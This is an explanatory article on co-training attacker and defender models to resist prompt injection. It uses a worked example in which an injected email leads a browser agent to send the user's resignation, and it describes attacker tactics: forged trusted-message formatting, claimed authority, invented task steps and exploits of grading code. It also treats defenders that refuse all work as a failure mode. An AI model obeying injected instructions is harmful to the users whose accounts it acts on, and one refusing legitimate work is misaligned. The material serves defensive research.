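# Training attacker and defender models against each other so that AI systems follow the right instructions

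## Conflicting instructions, prompt injection and trained attackers

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction that he has no authority to give into text that the model will read. If the model obeys, the attacker can do whatever the software can do, which may include reading private files, sending mail or spending money. The risk grew when companies began to release language models as *agents*, programs that browse websites, open inboxes and run commands for a user, because agents spend much of their time reading text written by strangers.

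Developers can train a model to resist prompt injections by exposing it to attacks, which a second language model can write. The second model is called the *attacker*, and the model being trained to resist is the *defender*. The defender encounters the injections during an ordinary task and should ignore them and finish the task. In the most ambitious form of the method, the attacker is trained too, so each model's job gets harder as the other improves. The defender will very likely get better at resisting the attacker it trains against, but the method's value depends on whether it also gets better at resisting others, which is much less certain.

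### Why a model needs a rule of precedence

A language model processes all its input as a single sequence of *tokens* (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The company's safety rules, the user's request and the web page the agent just opened are all part of that sequence.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that nothing in the data can run as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for something similar in language models, but in an April 2023 update he called it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for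 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is hard because a database handles commands and data differently by design, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

So the model has to infer a message's authority or rely on labels attached to the text. Chat formats provide these labels by wrapping each message in special tokens that give its role: a *system* message from the company that provides the model, a *developer* message from whoever built the application, a *user* message, or a *tool* message containing whatever a search engine, inbox or program returned. The tokens have no built-in authority, so the model must learn how to treat them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested a system message that spelled out the ranking of these roles,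 and found that training on examples worked far better. But a model that has learned to trust the labels will also trust a false one. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites attacks that forge the formatting of a trusted message inside a tool's output, and concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement.

The rule that the model should learn goes by the name of *instruction precedence*, or the instruction hierarchy: when instructions conflict, those from more trusted sources prevail. OpenAI's ranking runs system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state it formally. In slightly simpler notation, write $A_0$ for everything the model could reply, and $S_i$ for the replies that comply with the $i$-th role, counting down from the most trusted. After hearing that role, the model may choose from

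$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap S_i, \quad \text{or simply } A_i = A_{i-1} \text{ when the two sets share no reply.}$$

Each role in turn may narrow the set of acceptable responses, but the model disregards a role's instructions if they would leave no acceptable response. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a simple example in which a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, but the user asks for just the answer. No response satisfies both, so the model disregards the user's demand and offers a first step towards the solution.

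### Direct and indirect injection

In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override the system's or the developer's instructions, for example by telling a car dealer's chatbot that it has new orders and must sell him a car for a dollar. An *indirect* injection is placed in content that the model reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without touching the recruiter's system, hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and listed ways to deliver it, such as planting text on pages that a search will probably retrieve or emailing the victim.

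Both kinds differ from a *jailbreak*, which is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its safety training is meant to prevent. A jailbreak does not have to contradict any instruction in the conversation.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) contains an example of indirect injection that is worth following closely. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write to the user's chief executive and resign. Later the user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email in the course of this work, takes the instruction in it as authoritative, and sends the resignation. It never writes the out-of-office reply. (The attack came from OpenAI's own trained attacker, which the company was using to harden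 the product.)

The user has authority here, within limits set by OpenAI. The sender of the email has none, and nothing he writes can give him any, even text that claims to come from the user or an administrator. The agent may use the email as information. It should then write the out-of-office reply without contacting the chief executive.

The formal rule above does not quite deliver this result. The user's request allows any response that includes an out-of-office reply, and the email allows any response that includes a resignation letter. A response with both satisfies both, so on a literal reading the agent should do both. Nobody who asks for an out-of-office reply wants to resign as well, but the model has to infer that prohibition because the user never stated it. OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions.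 *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first edition, quotes a blunter rule that, by default, any instructions in quoted text, attachments or tool outputs must be "treated as information rather than instructions to follow". On that reading, the email is not ranked against the user's request at all.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) made the same choice in training, and assumed that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool was illegitimate. They knew this was crude. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the model should follow a link labelled "click here" for a basketball score if the user asked for the score.

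If the agent spots the injection and abandons the whole job, it sends no resignation, but the user goes on holiday without an out-of-office reply. Anyone who can send an email can then stop the agent from working, which Greshake and colleagues count among the threats as denial of service. Wallace and colleagues therefore asked for a refusal only where the model has no other way to proceed; otherwise it should ignore the bad instruction and carry on. This is hard to train because a model can avoid every injection by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues describe this shortcut as a rule like "if you see a password, refuse". To block it, they added tasks in which the password is not confidential and a refusal counts as a failure.

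### Learning from reward, and measuring the result

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts. The model with its current weights is a *policy* $\pi_\theta$, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given what it has read so far. Drawing tokens from it until the task ends gives a *rollout* $\tau$, a complete run including reasoning, tool calls and answer. A grader, which may be a short program or another model, gives the rollout a *reward* $R(\tau)$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$. Suppose the Atlas agent does the out-of-office task eight times with the malicious email in the inbox. In five runs it writes the reply and earns 1; in the other three it sends the resignation and earns 0. The *update* makes the choices in the five good runs more probable and those in the three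 bad runs less probable, and the cycle repeats. Unlike supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce fixed examples, this method doesn't require anyone to write out a correct answer. However, the model learns whatever earns reward, including tricks that the designer overlooked.

An attacker model can learn by the same procedure. Its rollout ends in an email instead of a reply, and it receives a reward when the resignation is sent.

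The usual measure of the outcome is the *attack success rate*, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on its largest trained attacker, uses both in different experiments. The two can give very different numbers, so a success rate means little unless the number of tries is also reported. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with twenty tries at a scenario breaks it about 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), and an attacker that learns from its failures may do better.

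The rate also depends on both the attacker and the defender. A low rate can come from a strong defender or a weak attacker, and when the rate falls during training, the defender may have improved or the attacker may have stopped improving. Results against attackers that were not used in training are therefore much stronger evidence that the defender is robust.

*Task utility* is how often the defender still completes the legitimate task. An attack success rate of zero means little without it, because an agent that does nothing also achieves zero. Measured utility also depends on which tasks one checks. When Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to respect the hierarchy, its score on their own test for needless refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00, but they had trained it on tasks of that type. On a similar test built from TensorTrust, an online game of prompt attack and defence, its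 score went from 0.91 to 0.90. In ordinary chat, its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, a modest loss that a test for refusals alone would have missed.

### Where the training attacks come from

The simplest source of training attacks is a *fixed attack collection*, a set of injections assembled before training that does not change as the defender improves. People or a prompted model may write the injections, or developers may gather them from real attacks on their products. The GPT-Red paper makes the standard criticism that such collections are limited in size, and that a model soon overfits to their patterns while remaining vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

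A *frozen attacker* writes new injections while the defender trains, but its own weights don't change. The one Guo and colleagues used is a model without safety guardrails that sees the high-priority instruction it must get the defender to break. It writes a message, tries it on the current defender through a tool, reads the grader's verdict and revises, until it stops or runs out of tries. The final message becomes a training example. The attacks get harder over the run because, when the improved defender resists a message, the attacker sees that it failed and has to try something else. But every rollout starts from the same model, so the attacker can't carry over a trick that took many tries to find.

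A *trained attacker* keeps what it learns because training updates its weights to make successful tricks more likely. In *co-training*, the attacker and defender both train against each other during the same run. Developers can also train an attacker first and then have it write attacks for a later model.

These categories can overlap. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues trained their 2024 defender on a fixed collection of prepared examples, but the injections they placed in search results came from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. That attacker was rewarded for confusing the model as it was before the hierarchy training. Because the collection was fixed, it could not adapt to a defender that had learned from it.

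Papers often describe co-training as *self-play*. Strictly, the term means that one model plays both sides, as when a chess program plays against itself, so anything it learns on one side is available on the other. The GPT-Red paper uses the term more loosely, for an attacker and a group of defenders that train at the same time with separate weights. Such a defender benefits from the attacker's discoveries only by facing those attacks in training. Papers on prompt injection usually use the looser sense.

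### From the first trained attackers to production

The idea of using one language model to find another's faults is slightly older than the term "prompt injection". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to search for questions that would make a large DeepMind chatbot say offensive things. (*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults before others do.) The attacking model wrote half a million opening questions, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply. After the attacker was trained with reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40%. But its questions also became less varied, a tendency trained attackers have had from the start. Of the new questions, 78% contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. This happened despite a penalty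 for straying too far from the attacker's starting point, which was meant to prevent such a collapse but was set at its weakest in that run.

That was in February 2022. In September, Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after Riley Goodside showed that a line in a text to be translated could make GPT-3 write something else instead of translating. The work on indirect injection followed in February 2023.

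*The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024) cites earlier work that trained models to ignore any instruction in the user's input, so *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is a little generous in calling it the first training-based response to the problem. The 2024 paper added a ranking with several levels and a model that still follows lower-ranked instructions when they do no harm. For harmful instructions, its main method was to train the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. In the Atlas case, that would be a plain out-of-office reply. The paper reports robustness gains of up to 63% for GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned this way, and up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the training data. It adds that the models are probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and lists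 more explicit adversarial training as future work.

Outside testing soon found the same vulnerability. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the model in July 2024 and found that the hierarchy made little difference to common injections. His tests were brief and informal, with no success rates, so they don't show how much the training had helped, but they do show that a determined person could still get through. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. One reason it gives is that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This raises the concern that a defender trained against a single attacker may fail against a different one.

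Nonetheless, by 2026 OpenAI had used trained attackers to help train each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the GPT-Red paper.

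## How a training round works in simulated web pages, emails and tool outputs

Wallace and colleagues describe the co-training behind GPT-Red as a loop of seven steps. The Atlas agent's out-of-office request can serve to follow one round, with a simulated email account in place of a real one. The attacker and the defenders start as strong reasoning models, and each round then runs like this:

1. The training program samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, the files on the agent's computer and one defender from a pool. In this case the user has asked for an out-of-office reply.
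2. The program picks an *insertion point*, the one place that the attacker may edit, and a goal that suits it. The paper's examples of goals include deleting everything on the disk and posting an API key (a password for software) to a web address. Here the insertion point is the body of an email, and the goal is to make the agent send a resignation. The attacker also learns some of what a real adversary might know, such as the user's last message.
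3. The attacker writes a draft and passes it to a tool that places it in the email, runs the defender and returns the result. It revises until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The program discards these trial runs, so only the final draft counts.
4. The program checks that the final attack is legitimate. If it isn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. The program inserts the email and resumes the defender from that point.
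6. Graders check whether the agent sent the resignation and whether it wrote the out-of-office reply.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models on their own rollouts and rewards.

The defender resumes just as the email arrives, so every attack in training reaches it. A real attacker must first get the agent to open the email, so these success rates measure how often an attack works once the agent has read it.

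The update needs attacks of the right difficulty. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, co-train an attacker and a defender that both start from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and use a common update rule called group relative policy optimisation. The defender faces the same attack several times, and each run $j$ gets an *advantage*

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_j$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. In the earlier example, where five runs out of eight earned 1 and three earned 0, the good runs have an advantage of about +0.77 and the bad ones about −1.29. These numbers set how strongly each run counts in the update. If all eight runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing. An attack that always works is therefore as useless to the defender as one that never does, although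 the attacker may earn a high reward for it. Wang and colleagues respond by giving extra weight, in both models' updates, to attacks on which the defender's results vary.

### Turning ordinary tasks into adversarial ones

Most of OpenAI's environments began as training tasks with no security content, such as researching a question or fixing a bug. The agent works as usual until it calls a tool, say to fetch a web page. The program intercepts the tool's output, lets the attacker edit a region that an outsider could plausibly have written, and passes the result to the agent. The rest of the task stays the same. This lets OpenAI reuse many of its existing training tasks to train the defender under attack.

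The content the attacker may edit depends on the task. In browsing tasks, from quick searches to long research jobs, the attacker rewrites the text of one website. In tasks that use *connectors*, which link the agent to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, it edits an email body or a calendar description. In *function calling*, where a developer gives the model custom tools, the attacker replaces the output of one tool that may carry outside content. In coding tasks, where the agent reads local files and remote repositories, the attacker changes selected files before the defender opens them or edits one tool's response.

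For agents that work from screenshots, the program fixes a region of the page in advance, such as a banner advertisement or a comment block, and the attacker must fill it with a picture from an image generator. In document tasks, the attacker may replace a retrieved file with a picture of a document, such as a scanned page with an added annotation. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, and on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, than on other attacks.

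The attacker in AgentSafeEvo writes much more. Given a scenario, a harmful intent and a set of tool definitions, it writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies. It can therefore practise attacks that would be impossible by editing one email, such as a tool description that exaggerates what the tool's results prove. An untrained model can't do this reliably, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on about 20,000 examples, half of them adversarial. But the attacker also invents the setting, and a made-up scenario may be less realistic than an edited version of an existing task.

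*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the website with a *world model*, a language model that predicts the next page from the earlier pages and the agent's latest action. The attacker chooses a step and requests a notice, which the world model writes into the next page in that page's style. Not having to build a working site for every task let the researchers train a third model to invent new tasks as the agent improved.

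### What the attacker may not edit

If the attacker could edit anything, it would not need to deceive the defender. It could rewrite AGENTS.md, the file where OpenAI's tools keep a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, and the defender would be right to obey it. Training on such cases would do harm because the defender would lose reward for following a legitimate instruction.

GPT-Red may therefore change only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, such as downloaded market reports in a slide-making task. The program usually decides where GPT-Red's text goes. It may also require the text to match the tool's normal format or stay within a length limit. Code and language models check the result. Wallace and colleagues say they assessed these checks qualitatively and found them highly effective, but they give no error rate.

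An attacker can also cheat by removing information that the task depends on. If it replaces a receipt with a picture, the picture must keep the facts and figures the user asked about, or the defender will fail however well it behaves. The world model in AdvSim2Real, which learned from real web pages, provides a looser check. It softens or drops implausible requests, such as one to remove the whole site, and the attacker gets no reward unless the injection appears on the page. But the world model may also drop a button needed for the task. Hashmi and colleagues did not verify that tasks remained possible after an injection, so some of the failures they attribute to attacks may have been unavoidable.

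### Rules that a program can check

Even a valid attack may exploit the grader instead of testing the defender's judgement. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading code would fail any such reply, although the rule arguably allowed it. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

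IH-Challenge, the training set built by Guo and colleagues, tries to limit the problem by keeping its tasks very simple. Each task puts a rule in a high-priority message and leaves an empty slot in a lower-priority one. For example, the system message might give the model a PIN and forbid it to reveal the number. The attacker fills in the user's message, and a short Python program checks whether the model's reply contains the PIN.

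The grader depends only on the high-priority rule, so Guo and colleagues could test it before any attack existed. They had a language model draft each task along with some replies that should pass and some that should fail. They kept the tasks whose graders classified the replies correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand.

A language model could grade a wider range of tasks, but it makes mistakes that an attacker would learn to exploit. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the system message required one of three lower-case labels, and the attacker told the defender to use a capital letter. The defender correctly answered in lower case, but the judge model counted this as a win for the attacker.

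The tasks must also stay easy under attack. If a rule involves counting words, an attacker can supply thousands of words, and the defender will fail because it counts badly, even if it follows the hierarchy perfectly. Such attacks are hard to rule out completely. In a task whose only relevant rule was to reply in valid JSON, a data format with paired brackets, one OpenAI attacker requested at least fifty levels of nesting, because language models tend to lose track of the brackets.

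Many IH-Challenge tasks have a single rule, such as including the word "kiwi" in every reply. Others combine two to six rules, and the attacker wins if the defender breaks any of them. In a third family, the model must find something in a message, such as the last city named, and report it in a strict format.

The remaining family of tasks penalises needless refusals. The attacker starts from a harmless request, such as asking for a dummy PIN to use in testing, and rewords it to sound like a request for the secret PIN. Ideally, a cautious model then gets it wrong while a model without safety training still answers correctly, which is evidence that the request is still harmless. When Guo and colleagues left this family out of training, the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831. Measuring robustness alone would have missed this decline, because average robustness rose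 slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957.

### Rewarding the attacker and the defender

The email task has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the agent sends the resignation and whether it writes the out-of-office reply. The table shows each side's reward for a single run under different rules. The AgentSafeEvo columns follow that paper's formula, and the other two use 1 and 0 for illustration.

| What the agent does | Defender, paid only for resisting | Defender in AgentSafeEvo | Attacker in AgentSafeEvo | Attacker, paid only for its goal |
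|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the reply, sends no resignation | 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Does neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes the reply and sends the resignation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sends only the resignation | 0 | −2 | +2 | 1 |

A defender paid only for resisting earns full reward by refusing everything. Wang and colleagues add a safety score of +1 or −1 to a utility score of +1 or −1, so the defender earns the maximum only by ignoring the injection and finishing the job. (If the user's whole request is harmful, a safe refusal earns the utility point.)

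Under this equal weighting, an agent that does nothing earns 0, the same as one that writes the reply but also resigns on the user's behalf. Few users would consider these outcomes equally good. A developer could give safety more weight, but too much would make refusing the better strategy again whenever the defender was unsure.

The attacker's reward in AgentSafeEvo is the negative of the defender's average reward, so the attacker gains from anything that makes the agent less useful, even if the agent never follows the injected instruction. This makes sense if the developer is worried about sabotage, but it suits theft less well, because a thief would probably want the agent to finish the user's task too, so that the user has no reason to investigate. The attacker earns no more when the agent does both than when it does nothing.

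GPT-Red earns its reward when its attack is valid and achieves the goal, whether or not the defender completes the user's task. The defender should both resist the attack and complete the task, so in one run the attacker can earn full reward while the defender earns some, depending on how the environment scores partial success. Wallace and colleagues say the rewards are typically asymmetric for this reason. In their direct-injection tasks the rewards are often symmetric, because the defender's main task is to follow the high-priority rule.

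Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, go further and can pay the attacker for the user's success. Their attacker trains against a fixed agent with the reward

$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}.$$

The first term records whether the agent carried out the injected goal, and the second whether it completed the user's task. The third comes from another model, which judges whether the new attack looks more promising than the best one so far. This term gives the attacker a signal to learn from when every attempt fails. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms.

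With this reward, GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80% when nobody attacked it. The comparison favors the attacker, which had up to 260 tries at each pairing of user task and attack goal and stopped once an attempt achieved both. Still, it shows that the interests of attacker and user can partly coincide. A real attacker would seldom know whether the user's task had succeeded, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer testing its own model would.

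When the attacker's aim is simply to make the agent fail, the reward must account for how the agent does without an attack. The agent in AdvSim2Real completed only about 75% of its tasks before training, so an attacker rewarded for every failure would often get credit for failures it didn't cause. Hashmi and colleagues therefore save runs in which the agent succeeded without an attack. They replay each run up to the chosen step, add the injection and reward the attacker only if the agent now fails. They call this change from success to failure a *success flip*. The replay doesn't reproduce every source of randomness, so an occasional flip may still be due to chance.

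### AgentDojo and BrowserGym

Researchers without OpenAI's private environments can use public ones. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It stores the contents of each inbox or account as data that the agent's tools can read and change. Some of that data, such as an email body, contains placeholders for injections. Each user task comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it, which helps attackers put injections where the agent will look.

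AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The first version had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals in the office suite, 21 and 5 in Slack, 20 and 7 in travel, and 16 and 9 in banking, for a total of 629 cases. Chen and colleagues used a later version with 949 cases.

After a run, code checks the data to see, for example, whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using language models to simulate the tools or grade the results, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool those models too. They report the attack success rate, task utility without an attack, and task utility under attack. A case under attack counts towards utility only if the agent completes the task and avoids every side effect the attacker wanted.

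A low attack success rate may reflect the agent's incompetence rather than its resistance to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting the injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can help detect this by giving the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user request, to see whether the agent can do it at all.

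*WorkArena* (2024) introduced BrowserGym, which gives the agent a real Chromium browser to operate. At each step the agent sees part of the site's state and chooses an action, such as a click. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) put existing tests of web agents behind this interface, so that researchers could run the same agent on all of them.

An AgentDojo agent reads short, structured tool outputs, and AgentDojo supplies the attacker goals and security checks. A BrowserGym agent must navigate whole pages with menus, forms and buttons, which is closer to what a product like Atlas does. But BrowserGym's makers designed it to measure competence, so anyone using it to train against injections has to add the attacks and the checks for whether they worked.

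### What the simulations leave out

Live websites change between visits, require logins and run code that no simulator fully predicts. Hashmi and colleagues tested their agent in a real browser, where the first stage of training raised its success rate on submitted forms from 26% to 44%. But the test used the benchmark's own pages, and nobody attacked the agent on them. All of the paper's results under attack come from the world model, so they don't show whether the agent's resistance carries over to real pages.

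Simulated sessions also often start with no history. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on web systems with several agents, had to extend BrowserGym's default session to preserve cookies, saved passwords and browsing history from one trial to the next. An attack that plants something in one session and uses it in a later one can't occur if the environment resets between them.

Training also usually includes only one injection at a time. GPT-Red edits one tool response or a few files, and the attacker in AdvSim2Real gets one notice per run. AgentDojo lets an attack fill several placeholders, but all of them serve the same goal. In a real inbox, two strangers might plant conflicting instructions, or one attacker might vouch by email for a web page that he also controls. A defender trained only on isolated injections might treat the second source as independent confirmation.

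Finally, the simulations contain too few instructions that the agent should follow. If every instruction in a tool's output is hostile, the defender can earn full reward by ignoring them all, but then it won't be much use when a user asks it to follow the steps in a manual. AgentDyn, a newer test bed described in *StepGuard* (2026), adds helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks in which the agent has to plan as it goes.

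## Game theory: what training against an opponent can guarantee

An attacker and a defender that train against each other are playing a game in the mathematical sense, because how well each does depends on what the other does. Let $S(A,D)$ be the probability that attacker $A$ gets defender $D$ to carry out an injected instruction, and let $U(D)$ be the defender's task utility. The developer wants the defender that solves

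$$\min_{D}\ \max_{A}\ S(A,D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(D) \ge u_0,$$

where $u_0$ is the lowest utility the developer will accept. The formula reads from the inside out. For each possible defender, find the attacker that succeeds most often against it, then choose the defender for which that worst case is lowest. Without the condition on utility, an agent that does nothing would be a perfect solution.

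A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

If training reaches an equilibrium, the defender's robustness extends to every other attacker that the rules of the game allow. Suppose the training attacker succeeds 5% of the time at equilibrium. No other allowed attacker can succeed more often against this defender, because the training attacker is already a best response to it. If the training attacker's success rate is instead $\varepsilon$ below the best possible against this defender, other attackers can succeed at most 5% plus $\varepsilon$ of the time.

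A developer can't read $\varepsilon$ off a training curve. When the attacker's success rate levels off, the attacker may have run out of better attacks, or it may be stuck repeating a few. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the two sides in turns, ten steps at a time. The researchers keep the version of the defender from about when the attacker's reward levels off, because they expect that further training would only risk overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow set of strategies.

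### The Self-RedTeam theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a guarantee for an idealised version of Self-RedTeam, their method for training a model to handle harmful requests. One model plays both sides. As attacker it writes a prompt $y_A$, and as defender it gives an answer $y_D$. A judge model scores the exchange with a number $r$, which is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses:

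$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right].$$

The defender maximises $r$ here because $r$ measures safety instead of attack success. By Theorem 1, the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium, so every answer is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that sent only that prompt would force the score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker is a best response, so it must do at least as well, and the score at equilibrium must be −1. But the defender could raise the score to at least 0 by refusing every prompt, which is always safe, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

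The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models normally sample their answers at random. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that answers a prompt unsafely half the time and perfectly the other half averages exactly 0, so it meets this bound. The theorem also defines "safe" by the judge's ratings, so it doesn't rule out harm that the judge misses.

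The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues make clear. The defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, which they take as a sign that training came close enough to one. But that rate comes from games against the defender's own attacker, which may be weak.

The guarantee also covers only attacks that the attacker can produce. The proof requires an attacker that sends the dangerous prompt every time, and training may never find that prompt. Even rare failures matter a great deal here. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which a safety monitor misjudges an arbitrarily small share of sampled conversations, yet an attacker who aims for those conversations wins every time.

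A defender can meet a perfect safety guarantee and still be useless. The proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, and that defender satisfies the theorem. La Malfa and colleagues show that refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy if the game scores only malicious conversations. Liu and colleagues avoid this in practice by including benign requests and penalising the defender for refusing them. La Malfa and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which is to consider only defenders that never fail and choose the one that is most helpful in its worst benign case.

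Much of this carries over from harmful requests to prompt injection. The equivalent of an unsafe answer is carrying out the injected instruction, and the equivalent of refusing everything is doing nothing. The proof then works if every successful injection scores lower than doing nothing. The AgentSafeEvo reward doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that does both the user's task and the attacker's scores at least as high as one that does neither. An equilibrium under that reward would therefore not rule out the resignation.

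The guarantee is also less useful for injections, because a refusal leaves the user's task undone, whereas it is often an acceptable answer to a harmful request. The guarantee also covers only insertion points the attacker could use in training. If the attacker could edit only one email, an equilibrium guarantees nothing about attacks that edit two.

In some cases no defender can be both safe and useful. La Malfa and colleagues consider a message that is harmless in one conversation but completes a harmful request in another. They prove that a defender that sees only the latest message cannot guarantee safety in the second conversation without being useless in the first. An agent that can't tell whether an instruction came from its user or from a stranger has much the same problem.

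### Two tactics and two policies

A small example shows why training may never settle. Suppose the attacker can either claim an administrator's authority or present the injected action as a necessary step in the user's task. The defender has two policies, each guarding against one of these tactics. The table gives the probability that an attack succeeds.

| | Attacker claims authority | Attacker invents a task step |
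|---|---|---|
| Defender guards against false authority | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Defender guards against false task steps | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose the developer trains each side in turn until it reaches a best response to the other. The defender starts by guarding against false authority, so the attacker learns to invent task steps and succeeds 60% of the time. The defender then learns to guard against invented steps, and the rate drops to 10%. The attacker goes back to claiming authority, the rate returns to 60%, and the defender goes back to guarding against false authority. A developer who measured only after each round of defender training would see 10% every time, although an attacker free to choose its tactic could always get 60%.

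The defender can do better by choosing at random. If it guards against false authority with probability $p$, the two tactics succeed with probabilities

$$0.1p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.5p \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.$$

The attacker will use whichever is larger, so the defender's best choice is $p = 1/2$, which makes both equal to 0.35. In the game's only equilibrium, the attacker also uses each tactic half the time, because otherwise the defender would guard against the one used more often.

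But 0.35 is the best result only for a defender limited to these two policies and mixtures of them. A language model can read the email before choosing how to guard against it. If it trains on both tactics, it may learn to recognise either, which would add a third row to the table. If each tactic succeeded against this new policy at a rate of 0.1, the defender's worst case would be 0.1, and even a rate of 0.2 for each would beat the mixture.

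A real model may be unable to guard against both tactics if learning to resist one weakens its resistance to the other. Developers can reduce this risk by training the defender against several attackers, or against saved earlier versions of one attacker, so that old tactics keep appearing. A defender that learned not to follow instructions in a stranger's email might also resist a third tactic, while one that learned only a warning sign for each of the first two probably wouldn't.

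### When the rewards are not exact opposites

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* against making the attacker's reward the negative of the defender's. Their method, AdvGame, also concerns harmful requests. The attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request without changing its meaning. The defender should help with a benign request and answer a harmful one with safe, related information, which they call a deflection. In a zero-sum version, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, since gibberish is neither help nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender less robust.

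They therefore give the attacker the reverse of the defender's goals. The attacker earns reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A similar scheme might suit prompt injection. The attacker would earn reward for getting the agent either to obey a stranger or to ignore a manual that the user had told it to follow.

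With $\rho$ for the attacker's policy and $\pi$ for the defender's, each side solves its own problem:

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}} - \beta \log \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{ref}}}\right], \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

The second term in each is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. It helps keep the text readable.

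Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The defender reads the attack before replying, so the researchers treat choosing the best reply to each attack as a separate problem. They take each problem to have a single solution, which doesn't depend on how often the attacker uses that attack. Once the defender's replies are fixed, the attacker's problem also has a single solution.

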